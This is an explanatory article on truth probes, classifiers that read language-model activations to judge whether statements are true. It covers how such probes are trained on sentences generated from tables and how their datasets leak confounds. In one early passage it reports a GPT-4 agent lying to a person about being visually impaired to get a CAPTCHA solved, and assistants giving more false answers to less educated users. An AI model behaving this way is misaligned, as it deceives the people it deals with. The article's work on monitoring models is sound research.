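# Truth probes trained on true and false sentences generated from tables

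## What is a truth probe, and why train it on sentences made from tables?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. To train one, researchers run hundreds or thousands of statements labelled true or false through the model, record these numbers for each statement, and fit the classifier to the labels, leaving the model unchanged. If the classifier then correctly sorts statements from outside its training data, some pattern in the numbers correlates with truth.

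Much of the training data comes from tables. For example, a researcher takes a table of cities and their countries, writes a template such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and has a script fill it in, using the right country for a true sentence and a wrong one for a false sentence. This produces hundreds of sentences that differ only in the two names.

Researchers look inside a model because its output is a poor guide to the information it holds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) note that assistant models give more false answers when the prompt describes a less educated user, and that an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be visually impaired. A classifier that works on the model's internals might catch such falsehoods. Probes also take little compute to run. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) call them a standard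 tool for monitoring language models in real time, and they train probes to detect six things, including truth.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the usual description of a layer, in which one part, attention, brings information into each token's vector from that token and earlier ones, and a second part transforms each vector on its own. The vector for a token after a particular layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) study in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers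 and 4,096 numbers per activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, and a typical probe uses one of those activations.

The probe uses the activation at the last token because only that position can draw on the whole sentence. At the word "Paris" in "The city of Paris is in France.", the model has not yet processed "France", so the activation there cannot depend on whether the sentence is true. In the datasets of Poulis and colleagues, the last token is always a full stop, which has the added advantage of being the same in every sentence. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, true and false sentences ending in "China" formed a single cluster.

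An experiment also supports placing the probe at the full stop. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", after two worked examples with the answers TRUE and FALSE. They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far each replacement pushed the model towards answering TRUE. As expected, replacements had an effect at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They also had an effect at the statement's last word and full stop, where most later work has put its probes.

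This convention has decent evidence behind it, but it doesn't always hold. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the same test picked out the full stop for city sentences but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary. A direction fitted at the last token also doesn't work everywhere else in the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that performance drops when such a direction scores every token and the highest score is used. Researchers mostly choose the layer by trying several. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers of every model it tests.

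### The classifier

Most truth probes are linear. Writing $x$ for the activation, the probe computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and an offset $b$, and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to convert the total into an estimated probability that the statement is true. The weights form a vector $w$ of the same length as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space, which researchers call the truth direction.

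Linear probes predate current language models. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached them to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. The probes are deliberately simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer from other information in the activations, whereas a linear one succeeds only if the model has already arranged the information so that a weighted sum can recover it.

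There are two common ways to get $w$. Logistic regression searches for the weights and offset that make the training labels as probable as possible. With $y_i = 1$ for a true statement and $0$ for a false one, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big].$$

The difference-in-means method involves no search. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

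$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The two methods can disagree, and a small invented example shows how. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Truth moves it sideways, 2 to the right for a true sentence and 2 to the left for a false one. A second feature, say how famous the city is, moves it along the diagonal. Three cities each appear in one true and one false sentence:

| City | True sentence | False sentence |
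|---|---|---|
| Obscure | (−1, −3) | (−5, −3) |
| Middling | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Famous | (5, 3) | (1, 3) |

The true sentences average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0), which is exactly the direction a sentence moves when it changes from false to true. But it is a mediocre classifier, getting four of the six sentences right with the threshold at zero. It labels the true sentence about the obscure city false and the false sentence about the famous city true.

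Logistic regression tends toward the direction (1, −1) instead, because the first number minus the second is 2 for every true sentence and −2 for every false one. With $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the probe gives every true sentence a probability of 0.88 and every false one 0.12, so it classifies all six correctly. But this direction is 45 degrees from the one in which truth moves the activation, because logistic regression has tilted it to cancel out the effect of fame.

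Marks and Tegmark use a picture like this to argue for difference-in-means when the aim is to find the model's own truth direction. If the aim is only to classify more sentences from the same source, they multiply the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how activations vary within each class. The corrected weights, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$, tilt the boundary much as logistic regression does, and the two boundaries are the same when the classes are bell-shaped with equal spread. On real activations, the accuracy gap between difference-in-means and logistic regression is usually modest. *How Context Shapes Truth* ranks logistic regression and the support vector machine, another linear method, highest. It finds that difference-in-means performs reasonably well and that a small neural network is weaker.

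### Scores, and what they leave open

Accuracy is the share of statements the probe classifies correctly at a fixed cut. Guessing gives 50% on a set that is half true and half false. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. In the example, there are nine ways to pair a true sentence with a false one, and the difference-in-means probe scores the true sentence higher in eight of them. The exception is the pair with the true sentence about the obscure city and the false one about the famous city. The probe's AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, although its accuracy was only 67%. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while 0 means the probe separates the two classes perfectly but scores every false statement above every true one. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC and call it the probe's error.

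A linear probe with 4,096 weights can generally fit any labels on 1,500 sentences, even random ones, so a high score on the training sentences is almost no evidence that the probe will work on others. Researchers therefore hold some sentences back and score the probe on those.

A harder test is transfer, meaning performance on data of a kind the probe was not trained on. We can apply both probes from the example to a second table, where truth still shifts the activation horizontally but the irrelevant feature now shifts it vertically. The true sentences sit at (2, −3), (2, 0) and (2, 3), and the false ones at (−2, −3), (−2, 0) and (−2, 3). The probes' ranking reverses. Difference-in-means now has an AUROC of 1, while the logistic probe drops to 8/9 because it still corrects for the irrelevant feature's old diagonal direction. We could not have predicted this reversal from held-out scores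 on the first table.

### What the table is for

A truth probe needs labelled statements about facts the model could have learned. If a model's training text never mentioned some small town, there is no reason to expect its activations to differ between true and false sentences about the town's country, which is the difference the probe is meant to detect. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, therefore require clear labels and facts that were in the model's training data. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very likely handle, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). Neither pair could inspect everything the models had learned from, so both had to assume the models knew these facts. That assumption is safe for facts about Paris but less so for the symbol of indium.

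Tables of well-known facts suit this need, and sentences made from them take almost no work to label, unlike sentences that people must check by hand. Azaria and Mitchell also collected 245 sentences written by a language model, and three people checked each one against the web. They agreed about 98% of the time, yet all three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Such ambiguities arise less often when labels come from a table, and the method can produce much larger datasets. Wu and Wei used Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts in subject–relation–object form, to build as many as a million labelled examples covering 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties.

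If every sentence has the same grammar and subject matter, the probe cannot succeed by picking up on style or topic. How much else the frame removes depends on the table. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and letter sequences of the statements, without a language model. The classifiers scored 46% on Marks and Tegmark's city sentences, no better than guessing, but 99% on their "x is larger than y" sentences. The numbers in those sentences run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a sentence ending "larger than fifty-two" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn this from the words alone. A probe's 99% score on the number sentences is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the model. The same score on the city sentences would need another explanation.

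Tables also supply matched pairs, a true and a false sentence about the same subject. In the six-point example, fame cancelled out of the difference in means because each city appeared in one true sentence and one false one. If we remove the true sentence about the obscure city and the false one about the famous city, the averages become (3.5, 1.5) and (−3.5, −1.5). Their difference, (7, 3), now points partly along fame. Fame has become a confound, a feature other than truth that correlates with the labels. Wu and Wei match their sentences closely, pairing "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps".

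This control has drawbacks. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that a probe trained on fixed sentence templates may not cope with freer language. They also object that random substitution produces absurd sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which resemble few of the errors a model would make by itself.

### How the practice began

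Azaria and Mitchell argued that a model that predicts the next words well should have some internal representation of whether the last sentence was true, because its truth affects what is likely to come next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a statement that this is a misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets.

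To look for the mark, they assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics. Sentences on five of the topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies) came from tables. ChatGPT generated those on the sixth, scientific facts, and people then checked them. Their probe, SAPLMA, was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They trained it on activations from two models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2, and tested it on a topic absent from its training data. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing. Servedio and colleagues later reproduced these figures closely and found from the code that the activations came from the last token, which the original paper had not stated.

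A single topic in that collection could mix several frames. The chemical elements topic, for example, included both "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". In a paper released in 2023 and formally published in 2024, Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and simpler datasets, each with one frame and one topic, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, or the comparison of two numbers. The datasets differed from one another, and some added "not", "and" or "or" to the sentences of another. This let them ask whether one truth direction works for all the datasets or each has its own, a question that the mixed topics had obscured.

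Both collections are still in use. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) uses both, and Poulis and colleagues (2026) based their factual tasks on the city sentences.

A good probe is close to perfect on those city sentences, but there are several possible explanations for its accuracy. The model may compute whether a statement is true and store the result along a direction. It may instead represent only that "Paris" and "France" belong together, or that the sentence was expected. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". It is therefore unclear what a probe's success on such uniform sentences shows about the model.

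## How does a table become a balanced set of true and false sentences?

How researchers make the sentences affects what a probe's success shows, because their choices determine which features other than truth correlate with the labels. A researcher first picks a relation, such as which country a city is in, and drops the rows of the table likely to cause problems. The researcher then fills in a template, or frame, which joins two entries, the subject (here the city) and the object (here the country). A false sentence keeps its subject and takes an object from elsewhere in the table. Finally, the researcher runs some checks and divides the sentences into training and test sets.

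Most of the difficulty is in generating the false sentences. Lima has one right country and more than a hundred wrong ones, and the way a script chooses among the wrong ones can leave patterns that a classifier will find.

### The city sentences

Marks and Tegmark built their city set from GeoNames, a public database of place names. They kept a city only if it had more than 500,000 inhabitants, shared its name with no other city on the list, was in one of a hand-picked group of widely recognised countries, and was not a city-state. For each city, they used the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." to make one true sentence and one false one. The finished set has 1,496 rows, so 748 cities met these conditions.

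The population filter makes it likely that the city appeared in the models' training text. The rule about shared names prevents errors with names like Hyderabad, which belongs to a large city in India and another in Pakistan. A script with data on only the Indian city could generate "The city of Hyderabad is in Pakistan" and label it false. The filters also remove city-states, because the repeated word in "The city of Singapore is in Singapore" reveals that the sentence is true.

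The list of countries is meant to exclude disputed cases, but it doesn't exclude them all. Marks and Tegmark give "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as an example of a true sentence. Most governments would agree, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014, and a model's training text probably contains both claims. In such cases, the label reflects the position of whoever compiled the table.

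Giving every city one sentence of each kind balances the subjects, as in the matched pairs described earlier. Balancing the objects is harder.

### Drawing the wrong country

Suppose a table has eight cities: four in China, two in India, one in Japan and one in Peru. The table determines the eight true sentences, four of which end in "China". Whoever builds the dataset must still choose how many of the eight false sentences should end in "China".

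The simplest script picks a wrong country uniformly from the other three. Each of the four cities outside China then gets "China" with probability 1/3, so on average 1.33 false sentences end in "China". With the 4 true ones, that makes 5.33 "China" sentences, 75% of them true. "Japan" ends only one true sentence, but seven cities can receive it as a wrong answer, so only 30% of the "Japan" sentences are true. Someone who knew no geography could get 67% of the whole set right by guessing "true" after "China" and "false" after "Japan" or "Peru".

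Marks and Tegmark anticipated this. They drew each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true sentences, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be disproportionately true. They don't explain how they kept a city's own country out of the draw. The obvious method is to draw again whenever it comes up. In the small table, an Indian city then gets "China" with probability 4/6, because four of the six rows outside India are Chinese. The Japanese city and the Peruvian city each get it with probability 4/7. The expected number of false sentences ending in "China" is

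$$2\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{4}{7}+\tfrac{4}{7}=\tfrac{52}{21}\approx 2.48,$$

and the share of "China" sentences that are true is 4/6.48, or 62%. This is an improvement, but it falls short of balance because the Chinese cities, half of the table, can never receive "China" as a wrong answer.

A third script shuffles the country column until no city has its own country, then generates the false sentences from the shuffled table instead of drawing countries. The false sentences use the same eight entries as the true ones, so half the sentences naming each country are true.

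| How the script picks wrong countries | False sentences ending in "China" (expected) | "China" sentences that are true | "Japan" sentences that are true | Correct guesses from the country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the other countries | 1.33 | 75% | 30% | 67% |
| By frequency, excluding the true country | 2.48 | 62% | 40% | 60% |
| By shuffling the country column | 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

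Shuffling works only if no object fills more than half of the rows, and in this table "China" fills exactly half. The four cities outside China must therefore all be paired with "China", and the Chinese cities with the other countries, so no shuffle that works can put the Japanese city in India.

On a long list of cities, the second method does much better than 62% suggests. Write $p_c$ for the share of rows that belong to country $c$. For every true sentence ending in $c$, the expected number of false ones is

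$$\sum_{d\neq c}\frac{p_d}{1-p_d}.$$

If China had a fifth of the rows and every other country had a tiny share, there would be about 0.8 false "China" sentences for every true one, so 1/1.8, or 56%, of the "China" sentences would be true. For each of the other countries, the share would be just under 50%. The country name would therefore be a weak clue to whether a sentence is true, which is consistent with the earlier result that Garg's word-only classifiers did no better than guessing on the real city sentences.

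Azaria and Mitchell used the same method but described it differently. For each false sentence, their script took the value from another row of the table, chosen at random, and picked again if that value matched the correct one. Common countries fill more rows, so the script draws countries in proportion to their frequency.

The method breaks down when a property has only a few possible values. Servedio and colleagues argue that some facts are easier to judge than others because an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city can be in any of many countries. The true and false sentences for each value also become unbalanced. Of the first hundred elements, 87 are solid, 11 are gases and 2 are liquids. Each solid element needs a false sentence, which can only end in "gas" or "liquid". Under the random-row method, about 87% of the sentences ending in "solid" are therefore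 true, and about 87% of those ending in "gas" are false. Someone could label 87% of the set correctly without looking at the element's name. Shuffling doesn't fix this, because solids fill far more than half of the column. The remedies are to drop most of the solids or to leave out the property.

### Spanish words, numbers and compound sentences

The other datasets that Marks and Tegmark built each balance the labels differently, and each leaves different clues behind.

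The Spanish set uses a list of common words with English translations and the frame "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." Half of the words got their correct meaning and half got a random wrong one from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted words with more than one good translation, such as "banco", which can mean "bank" or "bench". This left 354 rows.

Each Spanish word appears in only the true half or the false half of this set, so the subjects balance only on average. If the true half happened to get more of the very common words, a difference-in-means probe would partly pick up how common a word is. With roughly 177 words on each side, the effect should be small, but the pairing in the city sentences rules it out. A word's form can also hint at whether its translation is right. In one printed true example, "imaginar" means "to imagine", and the two words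 share most of their letters. A reader who had never seen "imaginar" might also know that Spanish verbs often end in "-ar", and would doubt a sentence that translated it as "neighbor".

The number sentences don't need wrong objects to be balanced, because each pair of numbers appears in both orders and exactly one order is true. Marks and Tegmark took the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that aren't multiples of ten and paired each with every other. This gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 sentences of the form "x is larger than y", of which 990 are true. A second set of 1,980 uses "smaller".

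They chose this narrow range to suit their plots. LLaMA-13B represents the gap between one and ten as considerably larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, so if the set had included small numbers, the directions along which activations vary most would mainly have reflected numerical size.

Although the labels balance exactly and each number appears 44 times in each position, the label can often be guessed from the second number alone. Someone who saw only that number and guessed "true" whenever it was below the middle of the range would be right 76% of the time. A classifier given both words can do far better, and it only has to learn weights that rise with the first number and fall with the second. This would account for the 99% that Garg's word-only classifiers scored here. No sampling method can remove this clue without also removing most of the comparisons, because a small second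 number tends to make "larger than" true.

Negated sentences take almost no work to make. Marks and Tegmark added "not" to the city and Spanish sentences and reversed the labels, so each negated set is as balanced as the original.

Joining sentences takes more thought. Their frame for "and" is "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]", with both statements taken from the city set. If each part were true half the time, both would be true only a quarter of the time, and three quarters of the dataset would be false. Marks and Tegmark therefore made each part true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, independently of the other:

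$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}=\frac12 .$$

In sentences joined by "or", each part is true with probability $1-1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.29. Both parts are then false with probability 1/2, so the whole sentence is true with probability 1/2. Each of the two sets has 1,500 rows.

Drawing the two parts of each "and" sentence independently keeps the truth of one part from predicting the truth of the other. An easier way to make 50% of the "and" sentences true would have been to make both parts true in half of them and spread the rest evenly over the other three combinations. But each part would then be true two thirds of the time, and the truth of one part would have a correlation of 0.25 with the truth of the other.

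Balancing the set doesn't prevent a probe from scoring well by judging only one part of each sentence. Among 1,500 "and" sentences, about 750 have two true parts, 311 have only the first part true, 311 have only the second part true, and 129 have neither. A probe that judged only the second part would be wrong only on the 311 sentences where that part alone is true, so its accuracy would be 79%. The same figure holds for "or". This is a realistic worry because the probe usually takes its activation at the final full stop, right after the second part. A score in the high seventies on these sets therefore isn't evidence that the model has combined the two statements, and scores should be compared with 79% as well as with 50%.

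Marks and Tegmark also adapted other researchers' collections to test their probes on less tidy sentences. CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, suggests a wrong entry for each one, usually of a sensible type. A typical false statement is "The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity." Using both the true and false versions gave 31,960 rows. CommonClaim contains statements written by a language model and judged true or false by people. It had more true statements than false ones, so Marks and Tegmark discarded the surplus, leaving 4,450 statements. This balances the labels, but individual words can still occur mostly in true statements or mostly in false ones.

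### Tables with many columns

Azaria and Mitchell made more sentences from each row. Their table of elements had columns for properties including atomic number, symbol, standard state and group, and they wrote a frame for each property. They downloaded the elements from PubChem, a chemical database, and the cities from SimpleMaps. The inventors came from a Wikipedia list, the animals from National Geographic Kids, and the companies from the top 200 of the Forbes Global 2000. The company sentences give a company's headquarters, its industry or a description of its business. Three frames for each of the 200 companies, with one true and one false sentence per frame, would make exactly the 1,200 sentences in that topic.

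Using more columns adds variety, but a script that doesn't account for a column's meaning can't detect whether two entries conflict. Azaria and Mitchell's script rejected a wrong value only when it was identical to the right one. That works for atomic numbers, where any other number is wrong, but not for industries. Their collection labels "Manulife operates in the industry of Diversified Financials" false, presumably because the table lists Manulife under insurance. But Manulife both sells insurance and manages investments, so the sentence is at least arguable.

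Frames can also produce bad English when the entries don't suit them, as in "The llama has a diet of herbivore", one of the paper's true examples. This does little harm if the false version is equally awkward, as it would be here with "carnivore". It matters more when a frame sounds right with some entries and wrong with others. Articles are the usual example, since a script has to produce "in the Dominican Republic" but "in Peru".

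Servedio and colleagues obtained the code but could not regenerate the false sentences, because the script had no fixed random seed, the number that makes a computer repeat the same sequence of random choices. They had to rely on the copy of the dataset that Azaria and Mitchell released. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, used a different copy, which Azaria and Mitchell had shared before the release. Five of its six topics have the sizes given in Azaria and Mitchell's paper, but the Cities topic has 7,573 sentences after duplicates are removed, compared with 1,458 in the paper. Two studies that report results on "the Cities topic" may therefore have tested very different sentences.

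### Relations with more than one right answer

Geography is convenient because each city lies in one country. Many other relations have several right answers for each subject, so an object missing from the table may still be correct.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built three datasets, on cities, drugs and word definitions, for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Their city set again comes from GeoNames, with a lower population threshold of 30,000. It combines the 700 largest cities with 700 random others, so it includes places as small as Mâcon in France. Marks and Tegmark deleted cities with shared names, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included a true pair for each country that has a city with the shared name.

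The drug set uses DrugBank, a database of medicines, and the frame "[drug] is (not) indicated for the treatment of [disease]". DrugBank describes a drug's uses in free text, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had to extract the diseases first. They ran two models that pick out medical terms on the opening sentence of each description, and added a disease to the table only if both models marked it. They also dropped any pair in which the drug or the disease never appears in a set of common text collections, on the reasonable assumption that language models would have learned little about it.

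To make a false sentence, the script draws a disease that shares no words with any disease on the drug's own list. This prevents it from generating "indicated for the treatment of lung infections" as a falsehood about a drug whose entry says "infections of the lung". The list omits uses that DrugBank mentions only in a later sentence or that only one of the two models marked, so some sentences labeled false are probably true.

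Putting a table entry into the frame can also produce a stronger claim than the table supports. One of the examples labeled true is "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors." PR-104 is an experimental drug, and doctors normally call a drug "indicated" for a disease only once its use is established. A model that had learned this and represented the sentence as false would count as wrong.

For the third set, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put nouns from a sample of the WordsAPI dictionary into three sentence frames, one each for synonyms, types and instances. A software package chose between "a" and "an" and made plural words singular. Some of the resulting sentences are clumsy, such as "Towner is not a type of a resident" (false).

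### Invented names

All three of these datasets contain sentences that a table of facts can't supply. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted statements that a model could have no information about. They couldn't use obscure facts, because nobody outside the company that trained a model knows which ones were in its training data. So they made up cities, countries, drugs, diseases and nouns for sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". These sentences get a third label, "neither".

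The names come from a Markov chain, a process that builds a word piece by piece and chooses each piece by looking only at the one before it. The generator first cuts real names into short overlapping fragments. With two-letter fragments, "ability" becomes "ab", "bi", "il", "li", "it" and "ty", plus pieces that mark where the word starts and ends. It then counts how often each fragment $j$ follows each fragment $i$ and turns the counts into probabilities:

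$$T(j\mid i)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(i\to j)}{\sum_x \mathrm{count}(i\to x)} .$$

If "in" occurred 20 times in a list of names and was followed by "ns" 6 of those times, the generator would follow "in" with "ns" 30% of the time. The output looks like a plausible city name because every short stretch of it occurs in some real city's name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used two-letter fragments for countries and three-letter fragments for everything else.

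Plausible made-up names sometimes turn out to be real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first checked the names by computer, using GeoNames for places, and then searched the web for each name that remained. They threw out a name if the search found a real one that differed by only a letter or two.

| Kind of name | Generated | Left after the first check | Left after the web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
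| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |

Well over half of the cities failed the checks. The invented nouns went through dictionary checks instead, and 3,305 of the 4,000 passed.

When checking drug names, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept a real drug only if one of their medical-text models recognised its name as a chemical, and an invented drug only if the same model did not. Any spelling feature that this model relies on, such as a typical drug ending, will therefore be more common among the real names than the invented ones. A probe that separates "neither" from the rest on this set might succeed partly because of how the names are spelled. The city set is less prone to this problem because its first check was only for exact matches in a database.

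Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used a second control to address the general problem of spelling. They reused the three datasets and added sentences about fictional things, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." A model has probably read about Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, but has never read about an invented place like Staakess. Names from fiction may also be spelled differently from real ones, so they ran the name generator again on the fictional names. This produced new invented places, including Eustapor, whose letter patterns match those of fiction. If a model treats Bikini Bottom and Eustapor differently, letter patterns are less likely to be the reason.

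The sets of sentences don't match completely. Dies and colleagues gave each fictional city the most specific location they could find, so Quahog, from the series *Family Guy*, is in Rhode Island. Some sentences about fictional cities therefore end in a real place, often one that isn't a country, while sentences about invented cities end in a made-up name.

The published counts for these datasets also disagree in places. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list 1,522 true affirmative drug sentences and 1,439 true negated ones, while Dies and colleagues list the same two numbers reversed. One of the published tables probably has its rows swapped.

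### Dividing the sentences

The last step is to split the sentences into a training set and a test set. A random split puts closely related sentences in both sets, because a table produces groups of sentences about the same item. If a random 80% of the city sentences go into training, about 80% of the test sentences have a counterpart there with the same city and the opposite label.

When one sentence of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the score tends to fall. A classifier that has learned from the training sentence to associate the word "Lima" with "true" will get the false sentence about Lima wrong. This may be why Garg's word-only classifiers scored 46% on the city sentences, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

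When a name always has the same label, the leak has the opposite effect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used about 55% of their sentences for training, 20% for calibrating the probe's confidence, and 25% for testing. They kept each subject-object pair in one part, so "Riga is located in Latvia" and "Riga is not located in Latvia" stay together. But the same city can still appear in training with one country and in testing with another.

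That is fairly harmless for real cities, since each appears with both labels, but invented cities only have the label "neither". The city set has 876 affirmative sentences about invented cities and 219 invented city names, exactly four sentences per name, and the paper's examples place Staakess in both Soldovadago and Marbate. If every invented city has four different countries and the pairs are split at random, the chance that a city in a test sentence also appeared in training is $1-0.45^3$, or about 91%. A probe could then do well on "neither" partly by recognising names it had already seen with that label.

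The solution is to assign each city, with all its sentences, to either the training set or the test set. Every test sentence is then about a city that was not in the training set, so the probe can succeed only by using something that the model's activations have in common across cities. Azaria and Mitchell go further by testing on unseen topics, but even their topics overlap a little. Sentences about company headquarters and sentences about cities both name countries, so a probe tested on "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" was already trained on many sentences that end in the name of a country.

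## Could the probe be reading word frequency or likelihood instead of truth?

In ordinary writing, true and false statements differ in more than their truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) identifies style, topic and frequency in the training text as features that a probe might pick up instead. Using the same sentence template throughout keeps style and topic constant. Frequency can still vary, because some names are common and others rare, and so can likelihood, meaning the probability the model assigns to the sentence.

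### What a fixed frame removes

In hand-written benchmarks, style alone can partly reveal which answers are true. The current version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, pairs each question with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each of the 1,580 answers with six numbers: how many negation words it has, whether it starts with one, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long they are on average, and how few of them repeat. A logistic regression on these numbers alone, without the questions, distinguished true answers from false ones with 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715.

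Negation was the most useful cue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negation words. This is partly because of the subject matter, since the false answer tends to assert a misconception and the true one to deny it. In other benchmarks, the labels are easier to predict from surface features. False answers in HaluEval QA average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, and the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same problem because it includes 10,000 examples from HaluEval QA.

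Probes learn these cues too. Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA's answers as training data. They then wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one, with an opening negation, hedging and greater length. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 27% of these pairs, compared with 63% of pairs with natural wording. Retraining it on 476 TruthfulQA pairs, selected so that the six features barely separated the answers, raised its score on the reversed pairs to 45%. Retraining on a random subset of the same size gave 24%, so the improvement came from the selection. But 45% is still no better than guessing, so removing the misleading cue didn't lead the probe to learn a better one. The damage varied by model, and the probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59% on the reversed pairs before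 retraining on the selected pairs and 57% after.

Most of the six features would have nothing to measure in the city sentences. No sentence contains a negation or a hedge, and length and repetition change only with the names, as when "the United States" replaces "Peru". In the negated set, every sentence has exactly one "not", whether it is true or false. The true and false sentences share the same frame, so their style already matches and nobody has to search for pairs to delete.

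### What the names can still give away

The names are the only part of a city sentence that varies. Suppose a probe responded to how common each name is, so that its score was a number for the city plus a number for the country:

$$s = a(\text{city}) + b(\text{country}).$$

If every city and every country appears equally often in true and false sentences, the average of $s$ is the same for both groups, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Fame cancelled out in the same way in the six-point example.

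A difference-in-means probe fitted to the whole set therefore learns nothing from word frequency, or from any other feature that is a sum of separate contributions from each name. It can only learn from features that depend on how the city and country combine. Truth is one of these, but so is how often "Paris" and "France" occur near each other in text, so balancing the set rules out word frequency as an explanation but not co-occurrence.

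The countries in Marks and Tegmark's set are only roughly balanced, and a training sample from it is even less balanced. The effect of this imbalance depends partly on where the probe takes its activation. At the last word, where the sentences ending in "China" clustered together, truth has to appear as a small shift within each country's cluster, while the probe can easily use even a slight imbalance between countries.

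Probing at the full stop avoids the most direct form of this problem, but the activations there can still carry information about the names. In an experiment described on an online forum, a researcher put "Alice:" in front of half the city sentences and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes at the full stop could still identify which name a sentence had started with. The names therefore still need to be balanced when the probe is at the full stop.

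As a control, the same researcher shuffled the weights inside LLaMA-2-13B. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned, but each word still enters the network as the same vector every time. Probes on the shuffled model could detect "Alice" and "not", but could not tell true sentences from false ones. Garg's word-only classifiers also scored near chance on the city sentences. Both results suggest that a probe can't sort these sentences by adding up clues from single words.

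Garg found more leakage in some of the other sets. Words alone gave 65% accuracy on the Spanish sentences, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 76% because there were only about 70 test sentences. The spelling clues in that set may explain this result. On CommonClaim, whose statements have no fixed frame, words alone gave 62%, with a much narrower interval.

### Why a balanced set can produce scores below 50%

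On the shuffled model, the truth probe did worse than guessing. Readers on the forum asked why, since a probe with no useful information should get about half the sentences right. They concluded that exact balance makes the test set depend on the training set, as it did for the two sentences about Lima.

Suppose 20 sentences contain "India" and 10 of them are true. A random split puts 16 in the training set and 4 in the test set. If 9 of the 16 training sentences are true, only 1 of the 4 test sentences is true. A probe that has learned to associate "India" with "true" labels all four test sentences true and gets 25% of them right. If only 7 of the 16 are true, the probe learns to associate "India" with "false", but 3 of the 4 test sentences are true, so it again scores 25%. A word that appears equally often in true and false sentences can't help the probe on the test set, because any surplus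 of true sentences in training leaves a shortage in the test set, and the same holds for false sentences.

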